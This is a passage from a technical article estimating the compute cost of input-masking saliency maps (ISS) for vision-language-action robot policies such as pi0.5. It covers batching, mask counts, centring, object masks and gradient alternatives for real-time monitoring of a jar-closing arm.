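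Most of the data is the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Waseem and Hassan (2026) calculate in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* that a layer with $n$ weights processing $M$ tokens needs about $2Mn$ operations and fetches $2n$ bytes, because each weight is two bytes. The intensity, in operations per byte, is therefore close to $M$, the number of tokens that share each weight.

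This number differs greatly between the parts of the policy. Jiang and colleagues built this formula into a calculator called VLA-Perf and applied it to $\pi_0$. The language model processes 800 tokens at once and has an intensity of 543, and the image encoder has an intensity of 321. The action generator works on only 50 future actions at a time and has an intensity of 54. On the RTX 4090, arithmetic speed therefore limits the image encoder and the language model, while memory bandwidth limits the action generator.

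Batching lets the processor fetch each weight once for several masked images. This helps the action generator, which spends most of its time waiting for weights. It helps the language model much less, because arithmetic already limits its speed and each additional image adds as much arithmetic as the first. On an H100, a data-centre processor, de Lasa and colleagues found that the action generators of three VLAs took only 1.15 to 1.33 times as long to produce actions for four requests as for one. The image and language stages gained much less from batching.

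VLA-Perf's timings for one run of $\pi_0$ make it possible to estimate the total saving:

| Processor | Image encoder | Language model | Action generator | Whole run | Balance point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor (for use inside robots) | 6.06 ms | 20.30 ms | 26.20 ms | 52.57 ms | 1,482 |
| RTX 4090 (desktop) | 4.02 ms | 19.79 ms | 7.25 ms | 31.06 ms | 164 |
| A100 (data centre) | 2.13 ms | 10.47 ms | 3.60 ms | 16.20 ms | 153 |
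| H100 (data centre) | 0.71 ms | 3.30 ms | 2.14 ms | 6.15 ms | 295 |
| B100 (data centre) | 0.40 ms | 1.87 ms | 0.91 ms | 3.18 ms | 219 |

On the RTX 4090, the action generator takes 7.25 of the 31.06 ms. In a large batch, the time per mask for fetching its weights becomes negligible, but about 2.4 ms of arithmetic remains. Each mask then takes 26.2 ms, 16% less than a separate run. The same calculation gives reductions of 14% for the A100, 22% for the B100 and 28% for the H100. Zhang and colleagues measured a 34% reduction, somewhat more than any of these.

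The difference probably comes from delays that the roofline model leaves out. Waseem and Hassan count about 13,000 kernels in one run of $\pi_{0.5}$. A kernel is a small program on the graphics processor, and the computer's main processor has to start each one. When the main processor can't keep up, the graphics processor waits. Without any remedy, one run took 111.6 ms on an H100, many times what VLA-Perf predicts for the closely related $\pi_0$. A batch needs roughly as many kernels as a single run, so batching spreads this delay over many runs too.

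### Other measurements of batching

Other groups have found much larger savings. Bansal, He and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, timed $\pi_{0.5}$ in batches of one to five requests, using the policy's official code on an H100 and an L40S, another data-centre card. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) reports timings for $\pi_0$ in batches of up to 32, using code from the open-source robotics library LeRobot.

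| Measurement | One run alone | Batch size | Time per run in the batch | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 79 ms | 50 to 200 | 51.8 ms | 34% |
| Bansal and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ on L40S | 73.0 ms | 5 | 42.2 ms | 42% |
| Bansal and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ on H100 | 42.3 ms | 5 | 17.4 ms | 59% |
| *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, $\pi_0$ | 344 ms | 32 | 23.4 ms | 93% |

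Batching saves the largest percentage of time on the system with the slowest single run. A single run there takes 344 ms, much of it spent waiting, and a batch of 32 spreads that wait over 32 results. The large percentage therefore reflects an inefficient single run more than a fast batch. For monitoring, the systems are better compared by their time per mask within a batch.

Compiling the code removes much of the same waste as batching. A compiler merges many small kernels into fewer large ones before the policy runs. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) found in *Beyond LLM Serving* that the action generator takes 75% of the time in uncompiled $\pi_{0.5}$ on an RTX 4090, and that compiling makes this stage almost eight times as fast. If the other stages stayed the same, the action generator's share would fall to 27%, close to the 23% that VLA-Perf predicts for $\pi_0$. Batching should therefore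 speed up a compiled policy less than an uncompiled one.

The time saved by batching also depends on the number of image tokens. On the same L40S, Bansal and colleagues found that a batch of five took 2.9 times as long as a single run for $\pi_{0.5}$, but only 1.4 times as long for GR00T N1.7, a policy from Nvidia. In the versions that Waseem and Hassan tested, GR00T's language model processes 156 tokens and $\pi_{0.5}$'s processes 712. Because GR00T applies each weight to fewer tokens, batching saves it more time, as the roofline model predicts.

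Batching may help more on a processor inside the robot. Jetson Thor has plenty of computing power but slow memory, so memory speed limits all three stages in VLA-Perf's estimate. *rMuscle* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes less computing power for the same chip. By its figures, the main layers of the language model need 228 microseconds for arithmetic and 237 microseconds for moving data, so a second masked image would almost double the time. The corresponding layers of the action generator need 1.1 and 29.6 microseconds, so they would still gain a lot from batching. Since the action generator accounts for half of a run on Thor, batching could save up to about half of the run time on that chip even if the language model gained nothing.

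### Cheaper masked runs

Another approach is to skip part of each masked run. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the time of one run as $P + TE$, where $P$ is the time to process the images and the instruction, $E$ is the time for one refinement round and $T$ is the number of rounds. Every mask changes the images, so ISS has to repeat the processing in $P$ for each mask. In well-optimised code for $\pi_{0.5}$, $P$ is the larger part of the run time.

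Zhang and colleagues define ISS by replacing a patch's token with an average token, although in practice they blur the pixels. Replacing tokens would avoid some of this computation, because the image encoder could run once for all 100 masks. By VLA-Perf's figures for the RTX 4090, this would save 13% of a run. But the encoder exchanges information between patches before the tokens are replaced, so the tokens around the lid may still contain information about its position.

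Running five refinement rounds instead of ten would save about another 12% on the same card. The heat map would then describe a less refined action than the one the arm carries out, and the engineer would have to check that both depend on the same parts of the picture. Another option is to process the language stage of one masked image while the action stage of another is running, but when de Lasa and colleagues tried this with $\pi_{0.5}$, they finished only 1.08 to 1.23 times as many runs per second. The language model's large kernels occupy nearly the whole processor, so the action generator's small kernels have to wait.

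### Whether ISS can run in real time

Zhang and colleagues are right to restrict ISS to offline analysis on the system they measured. VLA-Perf's figures for the B100 lead to a different answer for the replanning interval. If the image and language stages run for each of 100 masks and the action stage costs no more than for a single run, the total is

$$100 \times (0.40 + 1.87) + 0.91 \approx 228 \text{ ms}.$$

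Adding the action stage's arithmetic for all 100 masks raises this to about 250 ms. Both times fit within the 400 ms replanning interval but not within a control step, since one B100 could finish at most 16 masks in the 40 ms available for vetoing a command.

This figure is calculated from an optimistic model of $\pi_0$, and nobody has measured it for $\pi_{0.5}$. It leaves out the time needed to make masks and segment the image. The hand-tuned $\pi_0$ in *Running VLAs at Real-time Speed* (2025) reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed on an RTX 4090. If a large batch on a B100 did the same, 100 masks would take 300 to 340 ms. That still fits in the time available, but leaves little for segmentation or an occasional slow run.

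On an RTX 4090, Zhou and colleagues measured 194.3 ms per run of $\pi_{0.5}$ with the official PyTorch code and 46.0 ms with FlashRT, software written for fast single runs. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports 31.6 runs of the model per second on the newer RTX 5090, or about 32 ms each. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on the older and cheaper RTX 3060, nine out of ten requests finished within 254 ms. These tests used different numbers of cameras and action chunk lengths, so small differences in speed mean little.

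A hundred masked runs would take 4.6 seconds with FlashRT and 3.2 seconds with FluxVLA Engine if done one after another. Batching might reduce this somewhat, but by the roofline estimate, 100 masked runs of $\pi_0$ need at least 2.6 seconds on an RTX 4090, however good the code is, unless the engineer changes the network or its arithmetic precision. A desktop card of this class cannot produce a full ISS map within one replanning interval.

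Zhou and colleagues made $\pi_{0.5}$ faster still, at 28.1 runs per second on the RTX 4090, but their method is poorly suited to masking. It stores intermediate results from earlier attempts at the same task and reuses them for parts of the picture that look similar. When the picture differs too much from anything stored, it runs the full computation, which may happen often with images that have 70% of their area blurred. If the method reused stored results instead, the policy's output would depend partly on an unmasked picture, and the score would no longer measure the effect of hiding part of the image.

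An H100 comes closer to meeting the deadline. In measurements by Bansal and colleagues, each additional request in a batch added about 11 ms. If that held up to 100 requests, a full set of masks would take about 1.15 seconds, nearly three replanning intervals. Masked runs are independent, so several processors could share them. By the same extrapolation, four H100s running 25 masks each would need about 310 ms, soon enough for the next plan. Most of this hardware would serve only to explain decisions, since the arm's policy uses one processor for about 42 ms in every 400 ms.

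Each masked run would take less time with a smaller policy. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao et al., 2026) replaces the large language model with a small text encoder and reduces the policy to 0.2 billion parameters. In the paper's tests, one run took 31.2 ms on an RTX 4090, compared with 238.8 ms for $\pi_{0.5}$, and the average success rate on the LIBERO tasks was slightly higher (97.6% against 96.9%). At that speed, 100 separate runs would take about three seconds instead of 24. This helps only if the robot itself uses the smaller policy, because a heat map of TurboVLA does not explain what $\pi_{0.5}$ did.

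## Getting a usable answer from fewer masked runs

ISS needs many masks because each score is an average over random masks, and an average of a few values is unreliable. The number of masks needed depends on how much random error the engineer can accept, and the engineer can remove some of that error without extra runs.

### Where the random error comes from

Suppose that masks hiding cell $i$ change the action by $\mu_i$ on average. The change varies from mask to mask with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, because each mask also hides other cells. After $N$ masks, the variance of the score is

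$$\text{Var}\left(\widehat{\text{ISS}}_i\right) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + p\,\mu_i^2}{N(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a cell. The typical error is the square root of this, so it shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$. Halving it takes 400 masks instead of 100, or about 21 seconds instead of five.

Measurements on image classifiers fit this rule. ISS takes its masks from RISE, a 2018 method for explaining such classifiers. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) reports consistency scores for RISE maps of 0.957 with 100 masks, 0.991 with 500 and 0.999 with 4,000. The shortfall from 1 was roughly inversely proportional to the number of masks, as expected of a variance. The map's highest value fell on the correct object in 76% of cases with 100 masks and 87% with 4,000.

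The term $p\,\mu_i^2$ has nothing to do with the picture. ISS divides every cell's total by 70, the expected number of masks that hide it, but the actual number might be 65 for one cell and 76 for another. If every mask changed the action by exactly the same amount, all cells should get the same score. Instead, the scores would have a relative spread of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{N(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3}{70}} \approx 6.5\%.$$

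Some cells would look more important only because more masks happened to hide them.

Statisticians know this problem from surveys in which chance decides who answers. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, derive the variance of both common remedies and of the version with a fixed denominator, and their formula gives the same 6.5% for this case. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, shows that when all outcomes are equal, the random count is the only source of error and subtracting a matching term removes it completely. For ISS, this means subtracting the average action change $\bar\delta$ of all the masks before adding up the scores:

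$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1 - m_{k,i})\,(\delta_k - \bar\delta).$$

This step, called centring, uses only numbers that the masked runs have already produced.

Centring can change the ranking of cells estimated from 100 masks, because the subtracted constant is multiplied by a different random count for each cell (the number of masks that hide it). Zhang and colleagues argue that centring is unnecessary because subtracting a constant from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but this reasoning applies to exact scores. They also reject dividing by the actual count, arguing that such ratios are slightly biased, vary more and become unstable when the count is close to zero. However, Khan and Ugander note that the ratio often has the lower variance, and with 100 masks and a 70% chance of hiding each cell, the count almost always lies between 56 and 84.

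In the earlier example of a policy that uses only the lid, centring cuts the number of masks needed by about half. The lid cell scores 0.05 and a wall cell 0.035, a gap of 0.015. With 100 masks, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 0.0029 without centring and 0.0020 with it, so about 47 centred masks separate the lid from the wall as well as 100 uncentred ones. The reduction is larger when most masks change the action by similar amounts.

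Centring also affects the Nuisance Mass Ratio. In this example, the highest-scoring cells that hold 10% of the total uncentred score are the lid cell and four wall cells, so NMR@10 is 0.8 even though the policy ignores the wall. After centring, with negative scores set to zero, the lid cell alone normally holds at least 10% of the total, and the ratio is zero. However, Zhang and colleagues used uncentred scores when they found that the ratio correlates with task success, so an engineer who centres the scores would have to measure the correlation again.

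### Why 100 masks?

The error formula also depends on what $p$ means. If the 0.3 were a mask ratio, as one of the paper's tables labels it, each mask would hide 30% of the cells, and the spread from uneven counts would be 15% instead of 6.5%. Anyone reproducing ISS should check the meaning of $p$ in the code before comparing results.

Zhang and colleagues chose $N = 100$ masks and $p = 0.3$ after comparing 20 settings. At $p = 0.3$, they reported an error of 0.0055 with 50 masks, 0.0037 with 100, 0.0041 with 150 and 0.0053 with 200. Sampling error cannot explain the rise above 100 masks, because it should be half as large with 200 masks as with 50.

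The criterion is the mean squared difference between the actions for the original and the masked pictures. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues interpret the chosen setting as one where masking does not stop the policy from generating correct actions. That is a property of the masks and is little evidence of how precise the map is. A mask that hid nothing would get a perfect result, and the average change per mask shouldn't depend on the number of masks. Most of the rise from 100 to 200 masks comes from unfamiliar tasks, where the figure goes from 0.0064 to 0.0090. Differences between the 500 episodes sampled for each setting may partly explain the rise. The comparison doesn't establish that 100 masks are enough or that 50 are too few.

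A more direct test is to compute the map several times with fresh masks and check whether the results agree. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) applied this test to RISE with three independent sets of up to 32,768 masks. Only 389 of 1,000 photographs gave maps that agreed within the chosen tolerance. A monitor doesn't need such close agreement, since it only has to find the most influential regions. An engineer could repeat the test on a few dozen logged frames and use the smallest number of masks that gives the same regions each time.

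### Hiding objects instead of grid cells

Scoring a few objects instead of 49 cells reduces the number of masked runs the most. If a segmentation network divides the jar scene into the jar, the lid, the gripper, the arm, the table and a reflection, hiding each in turn, in all three cameras at once, takes six masked runs, or about 0.3 seconds at 51.8 ms each. Hiding every combination of the six takes 63 runs and 3.3 seconds. Scores computed from every combination have no sampling error, and they show when the policy can use either of two objects.

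The main loss is that the monitor can only score things on the list. A shadow or a patch of wall texture gets no score of its own if the segmentation network does not separate it out. Large objects may score highly just because hiding them changes more of the picture. An error in the lid's outline can leave part of the lid visible.

### Analysing fewer frames

The blending that ISS uses for skipped frames is a linear interpolation:

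$$S_t = (1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{prev}} + \alpha\,S_{\text{next}},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 between the two analysed frames. For the jar-closing arm, analysing every 16th frame instead of every eighth halves the computation, but every second plan then gets a blend of its neighbours' maps. If the policy relied on a reflection during just one skipped plan, the blend would not show it. And if its attention moved from the jar to the lid, the blend could show both at half strength, although no plan used them that way.

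Interpolation also needs the next analysed frame, which a running robot does not have yet. An online monitor can only reuse its last map, which gets older with each skipped frame.

### Choosing masks more carefully

Pairing masks is a popular way to reduce error in estimates of the Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each contributes in different combinations. The method runs each random mask and its complement, which hides exactly what the first mask shows. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps one common estimator. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that pairing cancels the part of the model's response that is the same for a mask and its complement. That part does not affect the Shapley value.

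Pairing each mask with its complement requires a symmetry that ISS lacks. At $p = 0.3$, a typical mask hides 70% of the picture and its complement hides 30%, so a simple average over both would measure a different quantity. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states that a mask and its complement must enter the score with equal and opposite weights. Setting $p = 0.5$ and comparing the masks that hide a cell with those that show it would satisfy this condition. Every pair then hides each cell exactly once, which removes the uneven counts, but centring does most of that without extra runs. If each cell adds a fixed amount to the action change, the second run of a pair gives no new information about any cell. Pairing is therefore worth testing on ISS, but the results for Shapley values do not guarantee that it would reduce the number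 of runs needed.

Adaptive masks direct later runs at the cells whose rank is still uncertain. This suits NMR, which needs only the top regions, but the masks can no longer all run in one batch, and the scores need reweighting to stay unbiased. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) also looks for the top regions, but compares every input against the same starting combination so that shared errors cancel. Each round takes one more run than there are inputs, which means 50 runs for a grid of 49 cells but only seven for six objects. The approach therefore fits object masks better than a grid.

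### Making each run smaller

The policy could also skip the hidden patches' tokens instead of processing blurred ones. Based on VLA-Perf's figures for the RTX 4090, encoding the images once and dropping 70% of the image tokens would cut the time per mask in a large batch from about 26 to 9 ms, assuming the language model's time falls in proportion to the number of tokens. All masks in a batch should hide the same number of patches so that the processor doesn't have to pad the shorter inputs.

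Removing tokens leaves a gap that may itself change the action, as a blurred square may. *DTP* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, because removing distracting image tokens during operation improved the success rates of several VLAs on a simulated benchmark. But it removed tokens from irrelevant areas, whereas a random mask also removes relevant ones, such as those showing the lid. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) more cautiously erases a patch's content inside the model while keeping the number and layout of the patches. This avoids gaps in the sequence but doesn't reduce computation by shortening it.

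If a mask changes only the overhead picture, the policy can reuse the encoded front and wrist pictures. This saves only about a tenth of a batched run on the same card, because the image encoder takes little of the compute. The language model has to process all the tokens again, since each image token in $\pi_{0.5}$ can attend to all the others. Masks limited to one camera also cannot hide the lid in two views at once.

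### BYOVLA, a masking probe on a real robot

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, used object-level masking to improve a robot's behaviour during operation. Their system, BYOVLA (Bring Your Own VLA), finds irrelevant objects that affect the policy and edits them out of the camera picture. It works as follows:

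1. The vision-language model GPT-4o looks at the first picture and lists objects and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the instruction. A segmentation model then locates them.
2. The system blurs one irrelevant object at a time, or adds noise to a background, and reruns the policy.
3. If the planned hand movement changes by more than a threshold (2 mm for objects, 1 mm for backgrounds), an image editor paints the object out or recolours the background.
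4. The policy acts on the edited picture.

The experiments used a WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. With no irrelevant objects present, the policy Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA brought it back to about the original level over 30 trials. Removing every irrelevant object without probing did not restore it. In one trial, the probe flagged a towel, an orange and a doughnut, and the arm succeeded once BYOVLA had painted them out. When BYOVLA also painted out a knife and a cup, the arm failed. Hancock and colleagues suspect that Octo's training images often contained such clutter, which would make an empty kitchen unfamiliar.

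The probe made less difference with OpenVLA. Irrelevant objects lowered the success rate by 40% from a perfect score. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25%, but so did removing all the irrelevant objects without probing. The evidence that probing is worth its computing time therefore comes from only one of the two policies.

Locating, probing and editing took about two seconds with Octo on an RTX 4090, and the single request to GPT-4o took up to three more. Both can finish before the arm starts moving, since BYOVLA normally probes once at the start of an episode and reuses the result. Hancock and colleagues also tried probing throughout the episode and found no further benefit, but nothing in their scenes moved except the robot and the object it handled. A probe at the start would miss a reflection that appeared halfway through closing the jar.

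They also replaced the probe with GradCAM, which combines attention values with their gradients and needs only one forward and one backward pass. It missed most of the objects that influenced Octo and failed to restore the success rate. With changed backgrounds, it did slightly better than no intervention. They tested only one version of GradCAM, computed at layer 6 with a cut-off that kept the top quarter of the score range, but they had adjusted the probe's threshold in trials on the real robot. *Beyond performance* used a modified version of GradCAM to explain Octo's failures in an industrial simulation, so a different variant might have done better here too.

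Most later systems are designed to decide what to remove with less computation. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) uses the instruction to choose which objects to keep and replaces the distractors with background. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's position and recent movements to keep the areas it is about to touch, and *DIVA* (2026) weakens irrelevant areas both in the picture and inside the network. These methods can improve the robot's behaviour, but they don't show which object the policy depends on because they don't test for it. *StageCraft* (2026) is closer to BYOVLA in that it doesn't intervene when the policy copes with clutter. It uses a vision-language model to analyse the policy's earlier successes and failures, and changes the physical scene only where distractors cause problems.

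### Random noise in the action generator

BYOVLA ran Octo five times on each version of the picture, because Octo's actions are partly random, and OpenVLA only once, because its actions are not. $\pi_{0.5}$ has the same complication as Octo, since its action generator starts from random numbers. If the original and the masked run start from different noise, the expected squared difference between their actions is

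$$\lVert \bar{a}(\tilde V) - \bar{a}(V) \rVert^2 + M(\tilde V) + M(V),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the action averaged over all possible noise and $M$ is the mean squared deviation from that average. Only the first term measures the mask's effect on the average action. The other two remain even when the mask hides nothing important. ISS also compares all 100 masked runs with a single stored action, so an unusual draw for that action distorts every comparison, and more masks do not help.

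The simplest remedy is to start every run from the same noise. Results from Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, suggest that this works well. They gave $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 the same 64 noise samples in 120 situations. A given sample pushed the actions in a similar direction whatever the robot saw. That direction closely followed the average of the noise over the steps of the chunk, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 for $\pi_{0.5}$, where 1 means the same direction. Most of the push therefore cancels when the monitor subtracts the actions of two runs with the same noise. Zhang and colleagues treat the action change as fully determined by the masked picture, which is true of $\pi_{0.5}$ only with fixed noise. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) fixes the noise seed in its analysis of the same policy.

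A map made with fixed noise explains one action, so it suits an incident investigation if the robot logged the noise it used. To find out what the policy relies on in general, an engineer has to average over several noise samples. The action generator can reuse the processed picture for each sample, so by VLA-Perf's figures for the RTX 4090, five samples take at most twice as long as one. Lee and colleagues also found that reversing the sign of the noise tends to reverse its effect on the action, so averaging the actions from one such pair should remove much of that effect.

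The noise can even cause a failure. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same policy succeeded or failed at the same task depending on the noise. Before blaming a reflection for a failed grip, an investigator should rerun the original pictures with fresh noise. If many of the new plans look sound, the original noise may have caused the failure.

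### How many runs remain

The table shows the effect of each saving separately for the jar-closing arm, with fixed noise and the measured 51.8 ms per masked run. The times exclude segmentation.

| Method | Masked runs per diagnosis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ISS as published | 100 | 5.2 s |
| Centred scores, in the lid example | about 47 | 2.4 s |
| Every eighth frame | 100, for 25 frames of a ten-second episode instead of 200 | 5.2 s per frame |
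| Paired masks | no known reduction for ISS | – |
| Dropped tokens | 100, with the computation of about 34 | about 1.8 s |
| One camera re-encoded | 100, with the computation of about 90 | about 4.7 s |
| Six objects, every combination | 63 | 3.3 s |
| Six objects, one at a time | 6 | 0.31 s |

Only hiding objects one at a time comes close to the 290 ms available for changing the next plan, and only with five objects at most. Nine would fit into the 510 ms available for stopping the task. Both object limits assume that the object outlines are ready when the diagnosis starts.

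## Replacing masks with one gradient computation

Unlike a masked run, a backward pass covers every pixel at once, but for only one output value. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest, as future work on ISS, a single-pass score based on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every action value with respect to every input value. They do not derive or test this score, but its formula follows from their definition of ISS.

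### From masks to derivatives

Because ISS blurs the hidden regions, a masked picture is the original plus a change in each of them:

$$\tilde V = V + \sum_i h_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the blurred picture minus the original inside region $i$, and zero everywhere else. The variable $h_i$ is 1 if the mask hides the region and 0 otherwise.

For small changes to the picture, the policy's response is close to a straight line. Multiplying the Jacobian $J$ by a change in the picture then predicts the change in the action:

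$$\pi(\tilde V) \approx \pi(V) + \sum_i h_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = J d_i .$$

The vector $g_i$ is the predicted action change when region $i$ alone is blurred. For the jar-closing arm it has 128 entries, because a chunk contains 16 commands of eight values each. The formula assumes that both runs start from the same noise.

ISS averages the squared length of the total change over all masks that hide region $i$. Each of these masks also hides every other region with probability $q = 1 - p = 0.7$. Writing $G_i$ for the sum of all the other regions' vectors, the average is

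$$\text{ISS}_i \approx \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + 2q\, g_i \cdot G_i + q^2 \lVert G_i \rVert^2 + q(1-q) \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert g_j \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the region's own effect. The second is positive if the region pushes the action in the same direction as the rest of the picture, and negative if it pushes the other way. The remaining terms come from the other regions alone. Centring the scores simplifies this to

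$$p \left( \lVert g_i \rVert^2 + 2q\, g_i \cdot G_i \right).$$

An ordinary gradient map differs in two ways. It shows the size of the derivative at each pixel without multiplying by $d_i$, the change that blurring would make. On a smooth white wall, blurring changes almost nothing, so $g_i$ is close to zero even where the derivative is large. The map also leaves out the interaction with other hidden regions.

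The monitor has to differentiate the action values first and then square the results. Differentiating the squared action change directly gives zero everywhere, because the original picture is a minimum: the squared change is zero there and can never be negative. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) describe the same problem in language models in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

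### Two regions that cancel

Suppose the policy positions the gripper using both the lid and the lid's shadow. Blurring the lid moves the planned position 2 mm to the left, blurring the shadow moves it 2 mm to the right, and blurring both leaves it unchanged. The squared length of $g_i$ is 4 for each region.

The ISS score is much lower. Of the masks that hide the lid, 70% also hide the shadow and produce no change. The other 30% produce a squared change of 4, so the average is 1.2. If $p = 0.3$ were the share of cells hidden rather than visible, the average would be 2.8. The ambiguity in $p$ therefore affects the score as well as its random error.

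Cancellation can also change the ranking. Add a third region, the rim of the jar, and suppose that blurring it moves the plan 1.5 mm upwards:

| Region | Squared length of $g_i$ | First-order ISS | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid | 4.00 | 2.78 | -0.48 |
| Shadow | 4.00 | 2.78 | -0.48 |
| Rim | 2.25 | 3.93 | 0.68 |

The lid and the shadow rank highest by squared length, while the rim ranks highest by ISS. Squared length describes the effect of removing one region, and ISS describes the effect of removing most of the picture. Squared length is arguably more useful to an engineer worried about a single reflection. Reproducing ISS requires the full vectors, because the interaction depends on their directions.

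### How many backward passes?

A backward pass starts from a single number, so the engineer chooses a vector $w$ of weights for the 128 action values and differentiates the weighted sum $w \cdot a$. The pass returns the derivative of this sum with respect to every pixel in all three pictures. Multiplying these derivatives by $d_i$ and adding the products within each region gives $w \cdot g_i$ for every region. This takes the same amount of computation for 49 cells as for 768 patches.

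However, $w \cdot g_i$ is one number out of a vector of 128. Computing the full Jacobian takes 128 backward passes, or 64 if the engineer needs only the eight commands that the arm executes. "Single-pass" is therefore accurate only when one combination of action values is enough.

The full Jacobian is a poor choice for a coarse map. Blurring each of the 49 cells in turn, in all three pictures at once, takes 49 forward passes and measures the actual change instead of predicting it. The Jacobian becomes a reasonable choice when there are far more regions than action values, as with 768 separate patches. Forward-mode differentiation doesn't help either. It computes all 128 entries of $g_i$ for one region per pass, but each pass takes at least as long as a masked run, which measures the change directly.

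A gradient is fast when the monitor only needs to check something specific. If the arm is about to pass close to a glass, the engineer can differentiate the gripper's sideways position at the last executed command. The arm's geometry then determines the weights, and one pass shows which regions would push the gripper towards the glass. Eight passes would cover all eight command values, each averaged over the chunk. Random weights are another option, but they add random error.

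### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues timed only forward passes, so the backward-pass times here are estimates based on their 79 ms. A backward pass needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the software computes derivatives only for the picture, and about twice as much if it also computes them for the network's weights, as in training. One backward pass of $\pi_{0.5}$ should therefore take between 79 and 158 ms. The run that produced the arm's action can serve as the forward pass if the software keeps that run's intermediate results.

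The backward pass goes through the action generator's ten refinement rounds in reverse and adds up their derivatives with respect to the processed images, which all rounds share. It then goes through the language model and the image encoder only once, so the ten rounds require less computation than ten full backward passes.

| Computation | Time after the policy's own run | Ready for the next plan (290 ms)? | In time to stop the task (510 ms)? |
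|---|---|---|---|
| One backward pass | 79–158 ms (estimate) | Yes | Yes |
| Three backward passes | 237–474 ms (estimate) | Only at the low end | Yes |
| Eight backward passes | 0.6–1.3 s (estimate) | No | No |
| Blurring 49 cells in turn | 2.5 s (from the measured time per mask) | No | No |
| ISS with 100 masks | 5.2 s (measured) | No | No |
| Full Jacobian, 128 passes | 10–20 s (estimate) | No | No |

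None of these meets the 40 ms limit for vetoing the next command. On the RTX 5090, where FluxVLA Engine needs about 32 ms per run, one backward pass might take 32 to 64 ms. The low end would meet the limit, but only if someone optimised the backward pass as thoroughly as the forward pass. Software that runs a policy quickly may not support backward passes, so the monitor may need a second, slower copy of the network.

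The computation should fit in the memory of a desktop card with 24 GB. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer, which for three pictures take up roughly 3 GB at two bytes per value. About 2 GB of this comes from the language model and most of the rest from the image encoder. The ten refinement rounds together need less than 0.2 GB, because they process only 16 future commands. The network's weights take up another 6 GB or so. These figures are again estimates based on layer sizes. On a smaller processor, the software can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which takes roughly one extra forward pass.

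The engineer may also be able to shorten the action generator's part by using fewer refinement rounds. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the official $\pi_{0.5}$ with one round instead of ten, on 500 episodes in each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. Success rates were 95.6 to 99.4% with one round and 94.2 to 99.4% with ten. Across several policies, using a single round cut the time per run by a factor of 1.5 to 3.4. A backward pass should also become faster, since it goes through nine fewer rounds.

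This shortcut needs testing on the jar-closing arm, whose chunks have 16 commands. In policies that Chen and colleagues trained themselves, a single round fell behind as chunks grew from 10 to 40 commands. Using fewer rounds than the robot does also means explaining a slightly different action, as with masked runs.

### Evidence from language models

The more serious doubt about the gradient is its accuracy, because blurring a whole cell is a large change and the derivative describes the effect of a very small one. Language model researchers have tested the same approximation in detail. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. They then copy the output of one internal component from one run into the other and measure how the model's answer changes. Each component needs its own run, as each mask does.

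Attribution patching estimates these effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each component's derivative by the difference between the two runs, just as $J$ multiplies $d_i$. This can save a great deal of computation in a large model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion places to patch in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a 1,024-token prompt. The approximation would save much less computation in a robot monitor with 49 cells, so its designers should accept less error.

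Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components in a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, and they conclude that attribution patching overstates effects by about a factor of two. That conclusion is shaky because, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, an ordinary regression line has a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores are equally spread out, so the low slope may only reflect the scatter.

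The estimates were still useful for finding important connections. On three tasks where earlier studies had identified the relevant parts of the network, attribution patching recovered those parts better overall than a slower method based on exact patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using the gradient to discard most connections and exact patching to examine the rest.

This works only if the gradient doesn't discard something important. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which it can.

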